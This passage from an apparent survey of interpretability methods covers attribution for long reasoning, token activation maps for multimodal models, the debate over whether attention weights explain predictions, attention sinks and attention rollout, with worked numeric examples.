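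Long answers make the problem worse. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools become extremely slow on long reasoning and tend to attribute the output to the model's own intermediate text instead of the original input. Its method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span of output at once and passes credit back through the generated text for a limited number of steps.

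*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recovers a single output by treating the whole response as fixed. Its score is the log probability of the stored response, including its reasoning, summed over all its tokens. The method computes this score once with the original prompt and once with the words of interest replaced by a neutral end-of-text token. It then divides the difference between the two scores among those words, giving positive values to words that supported the response and negative values to words that opposed it.

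A gradient can't divide such a difference exactly, because it describes only very small changes. DeltaTrace replaces it at each step of the network with the slope between the two runs:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

where $a$ is the step's input, $h$ is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the original and the masked run. This solves the saturation problem. If the feature in the earlier example has a value of 2 in the original run and 0 in the masked run, the score differs by 1, so the slope is 1/2. Multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the feature the full point.

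In attention, the weights and the value vectors both change between the runs, and DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. The word scores add up exactly to the measured difference, but this doesn't prove that each score is right, because another splitting rule could produce different scores with the same total.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the model Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the smallest area under the deletion curve, which is the best score, on ten of the tasks. On maths problems, its area was 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks in which the model had to look up several keys in a long text. On the hardest of these, its area was 0.352, against 0.429 for DeltaTrace.

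Scoring the whole response can also be misleading, because the answer may be a few tokens at the end of thousands. A word in the prompt can get a high score for affecting the wording of the reasoning, even if it had little effect on the answer.

### Which reasoning steps matter

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so an answer may depend largely on text the model itself wrote. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 chains of thought that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten difficult maths problems. They averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, and the paper attributed the answers to sentences instead of tokens.

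One way to score a sentence is to stop the model just before and just after it, make it give a final answer each time, and compare the answers. Calculations scored highest by this measure. But a calculation may be inevitable once the model has written down a plan, and the plan gets no credit if the model can't yet answer when stopped.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore also let the model continue freely. They generated 100 continuations with the original sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it. From the second set, they kept only those whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, then compared the final answers of the two sets. By this measure, planning sentences and sentences that expressed doubt or retracted an earlier step mattered more than calculations.

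Bogdan and colleagues compared the resampling results with two methods that use the model's internal attention. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and the attention a sentence received from these heads had a rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect in the resampling test. Blocking all attention to a sentence and measuring the change in later predictions gave a correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. They consider these correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. With correlations this low, the methods can still pick different sentences in the same text.

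Resampling takes a lot of compute, and it describes what the model might have written as well as what it did write. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which uses one existing text and estimates how each part of the reasoning affects the log probability of later parts. The number of model runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of parts. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its attributions were more faithful than those of the alternatives tested.

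Much of the reasoning may also come too late to affect the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) stopped three models after every sentence of their reasoning and made them answer. It left out problems that a model could solve without reasoning. A model's confidence in its answer usually jumped in a single step, and for gpt-oss-20b the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. That step came after 13–23% of the reasoning for a Gemma model, and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models often went on to question or recheck the answer, but their confidence in it stayed high.

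To test whether the later text had any effect, the researchers changed 20% of its numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. The final answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the text up to the jump and changed 20% of the numbers there, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the conclusion, because the model still had the intact early reasoning when the researchers changed the later text. The later text also had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs. Bogdan and colleagues showed that a forced answer can miss the influence of an early plan, so the jump marks when the answer became available, which may be later than the sentence that settled it.

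### Heatmaps for models that describe images

Multimodal language models such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL do have a grid when the input includes an image. A vision transformer turns the image into patch vectors, which the language model processes as tokens alongside the prompt. Part of Grad-CAM still applies here. For one chosen word of the answer, a heatmap can show where in the image the evidence lies, as long as the patch tokens still represent their own places. The heatmap can't show evidence in the text.

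The simplest approach treats the chosen word as the class. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for surgical images, takes the gradient of a word's logit with respect to the image features in the last layer of the language model and then follows the usual Grad-CAM steps. The choice of tensor matters here, as it did with "The capital of France is", because the gradients at the image positions are zero at that layer's output. LLaVA-CAM applies Smooth Grad-CAM++, a variant that averages over noisy copies of the input, to LLaVA.

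Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, object that such methods explain each word as if it stood alone. Their own method, TAM, starts from a simple map for each word $t$:

$$A_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(F^v w_t)$$

The rows of $F^v$ are the language model's final vectors at the image patches, and $w_t$ is the output layer's weight vector for the word. Li and colleagues treat this map as both CAM and Grad-CAM, since the gradient of the word's logit comes directly from $w_t$. The map is also the language-model version of Token-CAM, so a bright patch is one whose vector points towards $w_t$, whether or not the model used that patch.

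In one of their examples, the map for "fork" is also bright on a plate, which the model had mentioned earlier in its caption. Li and colleagues attribute the brightness on the plate to interference from the earlier word, but the map would have been the same if the model had never written "plate". The formula contains only the image vectors and the weights for "fork", and the causal mask prevents the text the model writes from affecting the image vectors. More likely, some patch vectors point towards both words, which is unsurprising for objects that often appear together.

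TAM's correction can help in either case, because it subtracts what the maps have in common. It combines the maps of all earlier words into an average $E$, giving more weight to words that are more closely related to the current one, and calculates

$$\bar{A}_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(D(A_t - sE)\big), \qquad s = \arg\min_s \lVert A_t - sE \rVert^2$$

where $D$ is a filter that removes isolated bright spots. The least-squares step picks the $s$ that makes the scaled average as close as possible to the current map. Suppose the map for "fork" has the values 4, 2, 2 and 0 on four patches, and $E$ comes only from "plate", with the values 0, 4, 4 and 0. The best $s$ is 16/32 = 0.5. Subtracting half of $E$ leaves 4, 0, 0 and 0, so only the fork remains bright.

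The subtraction can also remove correct highlights. If a caption mentions "a brown dog" and the maps for "brown" and "dog" cover the same patches in the same proportions, subtracting one erases the other. TAM makes an exception only for repeated words. $E$ mixes the maps of many words, so a map will rarely disappear completely.

Li and colleagues tested TAM on COCO Caption, a set of photographs with captions and outlines of the objects. They compared each object word's map with the object's outline, using the same overlap measure as Draelos and Carin.

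| Model | Overlap with CAM / Grad-CAM | Overlap with TAM |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.17% | 27.65% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.82% | 29.12% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 15.94% | 21.38% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 18.23% | 21.76% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.59% | 19.98% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 21.23% | 27.37% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.51% | 28.13% |

TAM improved the overlap on all seven models, by 3.5 to 6.1 percentage points. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the filter alone raised it from 21.23% to 24.82%, and the subtraction alone to 22.41%. The subtraction did more for words such as "is" and "the", which should leave the image dark. The share of the image that stayed dark for these words rose from 51.93% to 69.03%.

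Attention-based methods did much worse on the same model. Raw attention weights reached an overlap of 8.2% and attention rollout 5.74%, because they highlighted very little of the image. Attention sinks may be part of the reason, since *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that multimodal models consistently attend to irrelevant parts of the image.

Li and colleagues point out that all these overlaps measure plausibility. They did not run deletion tests, because removing part of an image can change the text the model writes. A filter that makes a map smoother and more object-shaped can raise the overlap without making the map more faithful, as Grad-CAM's averaging did in Draelos and Carin's experiment.

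*Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues, 2026) applied TAM to Qwen2-VL-2B's descriptions of 1,000 famous paintings. Maps for objects were only slightly more concentrated than maps for style or mood. The tenth of the image with the highest activation held 30.3% of the total for objects and 25.9% for words about mood. The average overlap between the object maps and outlines from a dedicated segmentation model was 23.3%.

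The model named the right artist about 82% of the time when it named one, but the right title only about 28% of the time. Neither the shape nor the strength of a heatmap distinguished correct names from wrong ones. For one painting, the model invented the title "The Kiss", and TAM still produced a heatmap for that title.

A map for a single word also misses image evidence that reaches the answer through other words. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an officer's cap affected a model's answer through words in its reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the relevant patch 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths, much as CAGE does, raised it to 2nd.

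Yuan and colleagues also found that words push image patches down the ranking when a method ranks both together. In one case, a model correctly counted two dogs, but neither of two existing methods ranked an image patch among its top ten tokens. Their method, VTRACE, rescales the image scores according to how much the response's probability falls when the whole image or the whole prompt is masked. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, it reduced the area under the deletion curve by an average of 18.0% compared with earlier methods. Most of this reduction came from following the paths through the reasoning. Leaving out that step raised the area from 0.187 to 0.273, while leaving out the rescaling raised it only to 0.200.

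## What attention weights show and do not show

Attention weights avoid several of the problems that Grad-CAM has on a transformer. The model computes them during its forward pass, so they don't depend on a gradient that could vanish or cancel in a backward pass. They are also easy to draw, because the weights with which one token attends to the others are never negative and add up to 1. However, if a classifier of film reviews gives the word "waste" a weight of 0.6, it does not follow that 60% of the negative verdict came from that word.

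People still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that attends to the sentences of a legal case, and presents the attention scores as a useful explanation of the model's predictions. To support this, the paper reports how the predictions change when the highest-scoring sentences are removed.

### What a weight measures

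An attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the factor by which one head in one layer multiplies token $j$'s value vector when it updates position $i$. It doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. A's value vector is (0.01, 0) and B's is (0, 5). The head's output is

$$0.9\,(0.01,\ 0) + 0.1\,(0,\ 5) = (0.009,\ 0.5)$$

Almost all of it comes from B, although a plot of the weights would show A as nine times as important.

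Attention weights also don't show which class a token affects, or whether it raises or lowers that class's score. Suppose a classifier computes the logit for "positive" as the dot product of this output with (1, 2), and the logit for "negative" as its dot product with (1, −2). B then adds 1 to the "positive" logit and subtracts 1 from the "negative" logit, while A adds 0.009 to both. The attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for both classes. Grad-CAM at least produces a separate map for each class.

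The rest of the network can also change this vector's effect. Another head in the same layer may add a vector that cancels it. If the vector already on the residual connection has a length of 100, adding one of length 0.5 hardly matters. The feed-forward network then transforms the sum. In a deep layer, as in the fur example, a score that is correct for B's position may not be correct for the word B.

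### Weighting by the value vector

The value vector is the easiest omission to repair. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite a head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ entering the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the matrix that combines the heads. They then score each token by the length of what it adds, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. If the value vectors in the example are the transformed ones, A scores 0.009 and B scores 0.5.

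They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT attends heavily to [SEP], a token that only marks where one piece of text ends. Earlier researchers had noticed that changing these large weights made little difference to BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this was because the transformed vectors tend to be short where the weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. So the two-token example is close to what BERT does with its separators.

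Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector and 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of frequent words such as "the" through their value vectors, and a plot of attention weights can't show this reduction.

In a second test, Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to a German word, then compared the matches with pairs that people had marked. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. That layer also had the longest weighted vectors on average, so it could have been found without the human-marked pairs. Like the overlap between a heatmap and an object's outline, this test measures plausibility.

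A vector's length doesn't show its direction, so scores based on length miss cancellation. If three tokens add the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), their scores are 3, 3 and 1, but the first two cancel and the output is (0, 1). Kobayashi and colleagues can account for cancellation between heads by summing a token's vectors from all heads in a layer before measuring the length. The score still misses cancellation between tokens, has no sign and isn't specific to any class.

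### Agreement with other measures of importance

Three papers in 2019 debated whether attention weights explain predictions, but none of them tested a transformer. Their main models were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running summary as they go. LSTMs and GRUs are two common designs, and a bidirectional network processes the text in both directions. An attention layer then combines the resulting word or sentence vectors into one vector for the classifier.

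Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should rank words much as other measures of importance do. They compared the ranking by attention weight with rankings by gradient and by the change in the prediction when one word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

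For bidirectional LSTMs, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes, and the average τ between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

A long text has many irrelevant words whose ranking is close to random, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that it should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores just as much. When they tested a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The recurrent encoder is therefore the likely cause of the disagreement, because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector before attention is applied. The weights apply to these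 mixed vectors, but a heatmap displays them over the original words.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, the main reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found this part of the work convincing.

### Removing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an easier standard. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the weights identify which of the attention layer's own inputs matter. To remove an input, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the classifier again. They used four datasets of question topics and review ratings, each with five or ten classes.

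Serrano and Smith found that removing the input with the highest attention weight usually changed the class probabilities more than removing a random one. But it rarely changed the predicted class. In their main recurrent model, which attends to sentences, the class stayed the same in about 86% to 91% of cases. This isn't strong evidence against the weights as a measure of importance, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith were still surprised that the class changed so rarely, since these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer.

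Their second test, a variant of the deletion test, is less affected by repetition. They removed the highest-ranked inputs first and counted how many removals it took to change the decision. For each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. For ten of the 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on more than half of the texts.

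The encoder mattered here too. Decisions changed sooner when the encoder was a small convolution covering only a word's near neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked inputs about as well as gradients or better. Together with Jain and Wallace's result for simple encoders, this suggests that attention weights are a fair guide to which inputs matter when each vector still mostly represents a single word. In a transformer, only the first layer starts from such vectors.

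### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's most disputed argument is that if a model would have made the same prediction while attending to quite different words, the original weights can't be the reason for that prediction.

They first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving everything else in the model unchanged. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word originally had a large weight. In one negative film review, the median change in the model's output was 0.006.

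They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. For many texts they found weights whose divergence was close to that maximum. In the film review, the original attention was concentrated on "waste" and the alternative on "was", but both gave an output of 0.01. The main exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the answer, probably because the evidence was in a few telling words.

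Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had disconnected the attention layer and picked new weights separately for each text, so the alternative weights did not come from any model. For a film review of average length, the search could adjust 179 weights, one per word, to reproduce a single output, so its success is unsurprising. They also argued that attention may provide an explanation without providing the only one, so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

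Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention by training the same LSTMs with the attention weights fixed to be equal for every word. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. If equal weights work this well, shuffled weights will too, so the shuffling test on these datasets provides little evidence about attention in models that do depend on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped both datasets.

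For the other four datasets, they trained adversaries, each a complete LSTM that learned to copy the original model's predictions while moving its attention away from the original weights. The researchers could adjust the distance between the two sets of weights. At an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51, the adversaries kept the original F1 on all four. So models with quite different attention can predict equally well, although the weights could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search.

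Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the adversaries' weights were useful in a different model. They built a simple classifier that processes each word without its neighbours, and made it combine the words using weights from another model. The table gives F1 scores. Its adversaries are more extreme, with divergences of about 0.58 to 0.65.

| Dataset | LSTM, own attention | LSTM, equal weights | LSTM, adversary | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, original LSTM's weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
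|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier on all four datasets, while the adversary's weights worked much worse on three of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter for the task.

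Helping a different classifier is a weaker property than faithfulness. The words that help are those that predict the label, and a model could attend to them while basing its answer on something else. For example, in the row for film reviews, the adversary classified the reviews as well as the original LSTM did, although its attention weights were nearly useless to a classifier without context. It could do this because an LSTM can move the evidence from "waste" into the vector at "was" before attention is applied.

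Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful account, and that the adversaries should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful account. The two sides therefore disagree less about faithfulness than the titles of their papers suggest.

For transformers, there is more direct evidence that a model can behave differently with almost the same attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that was told not to use a certain word. In cases where the model had a strong tendency to use it, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads, so a few heads may still have differed.

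### The non-uniqueness proof

The adversarial experiments found alternative weights by searching for them. Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives must exist for a transformer's heads when the text is long.

Take one head and stack the transformed value vectors $f(x_j)$ of all $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $T$. For one position, the head's output is $aT$, where $a$ is the row of attention weights. Every value vector has only $d_v$ numbers before the output matrix expands it, so $T$ has at most $d_v$ independent rows. If there are more tokens than that, some rows are combinations of others, and there are non-zero vectors $\tilde a$ for which

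$$\tilde a\,T = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (a + \tilde a)\,T = aT$$

Adding $\tilde a$ changes the weights but not the output. To be valid attention weights, the new weights must sum to 1 and none can be negative. The sum stays at 1 only if the entries of $\tilde a$ add up to zero, which is one more condition and requires one more token. A small enough $\tilde a$ keeps the weights from becoming negative, because a softmax gives every token a weight above zero. So whenever $n > d_v + 1$, infinitely many sets of valid weights give exactly the same output.

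Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, in a head with a dimension of 1, three tokens with the values 0, 1 and 2 and the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The second token has the largest weight in the first case and the smallest in the second.

BERT's attention heads have a dimension of 64. In a text of 512 tokens, the maximum length, each token's attention weights can therefore change in at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions without changing the head's output. A ViT-B/16 has the same head dimension and 197 tokens per image, so it has at least 132 such directions.

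Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. It equals ordinary attention on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two differ more as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the large peak on [SEP] disappears, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths. Effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that makes the weights unique and keeps them a probability distribution.

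In a given run, the model still computes one particular set of weights from its queries and keys, and it may never be able to produce many of the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative only if the head's own computation can produce it. This requirement is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection. The proof does rule out concluding from an output that it could only have come from attention to particular words. Multiplying the weights by the value vectors doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the example with three tokens, the weighted values are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 with one set of weights and 0, 0.2 and 0.8 with the other.

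### Attention sinks

In large language models, much of the attention goes to the first token, which usually has no bearing on the question. This token, called an attention sink, is either a special start token that many models place in front of every text or the first word of the text itself.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured the share of attention heads that gave the start token an average weight above 0.8 in three Llama 3.1 models. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. They write in the introduction that almost 80% of the attention in the largest model falls on this token, but they measured the share of heads above the threshold.

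Part of the explanation is that a softmax can't output zero everywhere, so a head that responds to one pattern must still put its attention somewhere when the pattern is absent. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when one has just occurred, and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. Attending to the start token therefore adds almost nothing to the residual connection, which in effect switches the head off. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the first token's keys and values are unusually short. Its key still attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries.

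The causal mask helps explain why the attention sink is the first token. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, so its vector never takes in other content. A start token isn't essential, since *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports sinks at the first position in models without one.

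Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. If every head in every layer blended the tokens, their vectors would grow more alike. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start token. They also found that small models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. This fits the argument because longer texts have more tokens to mix.

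Removing the start token raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in one small model that had always been trained with that token in first place. A model trained without a fixed start token had a loss of about 2.70 and formed sinks on whatever token came first. The increase in loss alone doesn't prove that mixing is the cause, since a model may fail simply because its input lacks something that was present throughout training.

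*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the attention sink forms in Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward step gives the first token a few enormous values. Over 98% of the vocabulary produces them when placed first, so the cause is the position rather than the word. Normalisation before the next attention step then shrinks the token's other values, which leaves nearly the same vector for every text. Attention heads can learn to use this vector as a default target.

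To find out which parts of this process are necessary, Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and changed one design choice at a time. Extra normalisation after each step cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%, so sinks do not require enormous values. Head size mattered more, as only 4.1% of heads had a sink with 8 dimensions per head, compared with 46.0% with 128.

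They also gave each head a gate, a factor computed from the token's current vector that can turn the head's output down. Sinks then disappeared, and the model predicted text almost as well. This counts against Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts. It fits the idea that heads need a way to stay inactive, since a gate provides one directly. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another proposal, which adds a constant to the softmax's denominator so that all of a head's weights can approach zero. The weights would then no longer add up to 1, and a small total would show that the head was idle.

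*BOS Summary* (2026), however, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds structured information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. In vision transformers, high-norm patches, which registers can replace, do hold this kind of information. Sinks can also occur elsewhere in a text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, the sink moves and often falls on blanks or on tokens that stand for missing words.

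### What a sink does to a plot

If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a hundred others share the remaining 0.1, their average weight is 0.001. On a colour scale that runs up to the largest weight, they all look blank. People usually leave out the first token and rescale the rest.

Rescaling creates a different error. Suppose one head gives 0.98 to the start token, 0.015 to "France" and 0.005 to "capital", while another gives nothing to the start token, 0.75 to "France" and 0.25 to "capital". Once the start token is removed and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, both plots show 0.75 and 0.25. But the first head takes a fiftieth as much content from the two words as the second, and if the start token's value vector is short, the first head adds almost nothing. An average over rescaled heads would count them equally. More than three quarters of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B have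 a strong sink, so most of such an average would come from heads that add almost nothing.

Weighting attention by the value vector handles sinks better, because a sink with a short value vector gets a low score without having to be deleted. If the sink does carry information, its score stays high, and the plot correctly shows that the head took information from it. But the score doesn't show which words that information originally came from.

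### When there is no attention matrix to plot

The weights have also become harder to obtain. Most large models run on fused attention code such as FlashAttention, which processes the queries and keys in small blocks, keeps running totals for the softmax and discards each block's weights after use, so the full weight matrix is never stored in memory. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that matrix would have 10 billion entries per head, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each.

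A researcher with access to the model can switch to slower code that stores the attention matrix, or recompute only the rows needed from the queries and keys. Explaining one predicted token requires one row per head in each layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads across its layers, so a text of 100,000 tokens still requires 1.6 billion attention weights. Users of a commercial model's public interface generally get its text and perhaps some token probabilities, but no queries, keys or attention weights.

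Some models also replace softmax attention in many of their layers. Linear attention, in its basic form, drops the softmax and adds each token's key and value to a running total:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\,v_i^{\top}, \qquad o_i = \phi(q_i)^{\top} S_i$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function and $o_i$ is the output at position $i$. The model keeps only the total $S_i$, so it has no list of weights over earlier tokens. One can calculate the factor $\phi(q_i)^{\top}\phi(k_j)$ by which token $j$'s value enters the output, but these factors need not add up to 1, and some choices of $\phi$ make them negative.

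State-space layers, such as those of the Mamba models, also carry a running state. In simplified form, each channel computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at position $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. If $A$ is 0.5 and $B$ and $C$ are 1, the third output is $x_3 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.25\,x_1$. The factors 1, 0.5 and 0.25 play the part of attention weights. Researchers call a matrix of such factors hidden attention, and each channel has its own, so a single layer can have thousands.

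Reconstructed weights share some faults with the originals. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adapted the usual measure of attention sinks to hidden attention and found a sink on the first token in Mamba too. This sink grew stronger with depth and was the dominant sink in the last layers.

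## Combining attention across layers, with gradients and relevance

Earlier layers mix information from different tokens, so a plot of one layer's attention weights can't show which words or patches that information originally came from. Several methods trace it back through all the layers to the input. The simplest uses only attention weights. Later ones add gradients, divide the output score among the parts of each layer, or learn from experiments which heads to rely on.

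### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. They call this attention rollout. It first averages the heads of a layer into one matrix $W$, whose row $i$ contains the weights that token $i$ gives to every token. To account for the residual connection, rollout then replaces $W$ with

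$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Half of each token's new vector then counts as coming from its old one. For a network of $L$ layers, the rollout is the product $A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$.

Take two tokens and two layers with the averaged attention weights

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the residual connections gives

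$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, token 1 takes 0.8 of its vector from itself and 0.2 from token 2. Following both parts back through the first layer gives input token 1 a score of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.53, and input token 2 a score of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.47. Each product is the weight of one path through the network, and rollout adds up the weights of all the paths from each input token.

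Suppose another model has the same attention matrices, but token 2's value vectors are zero in both layers. Token 2 then adds nothing to token 1's vector. Its only influence is to draw attention away from other content. Rollout still gives it 0.47 because the calculation doesn't include value vectors.

Rollout improves on a last-layer map in the fur example, where only patch 1 showed fur and attention copied that information to the other three patches. Averaged over the four final positions, the rollout scores are 0.5 for patch 1, 0.25 for patch 2 and 0.125 each for patches 3 and 4. Patch 1 now correctly has the largest score, but the other three still get half of the total even though their own content had nothing to do with fur.

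Rollout also assumes an even split between attention and the residual connection. No fixed split fits every layer of the ViT that Raghu and colleagues measured, because attention changed its patch vectors much less in late layers. With an even split, the path that runs only through residual connections accounts for $0.5^{12}$ of the total after 12 layers, or about 0.02%. Such a small share is hard to reconcile with their finding that a token's own patch still dominates late in the network, so rollout probably exaggerates how much real models mix their tokens.

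### Attention flow and the first tests

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the network as a system of pipes, where each entry of $A$ is the capacity of one pipe. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen output position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow uses the smallest weight on a path, while rollout uses the product of the weights.

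In the example with two tokens, at most 0.6 can reach input token 1 by staying at position 1, and another 0.2 through position 2, which gives a score of 0.8. Input token 2 gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The method calculates each score separately, so the scores don't add up to 1.

Attention flow is much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. Rollout adds only a few matrix products to the forward pass, but it needs the full attention matrix of every layer, which fused attention code doesn't store.

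The first tests used a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the [CLS] token's scores. At the final layer, the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

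The results were much weaker on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, when it classified short film reviews. Here the scores were compared only with gradients, on 100 examples. The final-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Part of the drop from 0.71 comes from the change of measure, because rollout's correlation with gradients on the small model was 0.54. But the fall from 0.54 to 0.13 is still large, which suggests that the success on the small model doesn't carry over to a larger pretrained one.

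### Causal masks and deep networks

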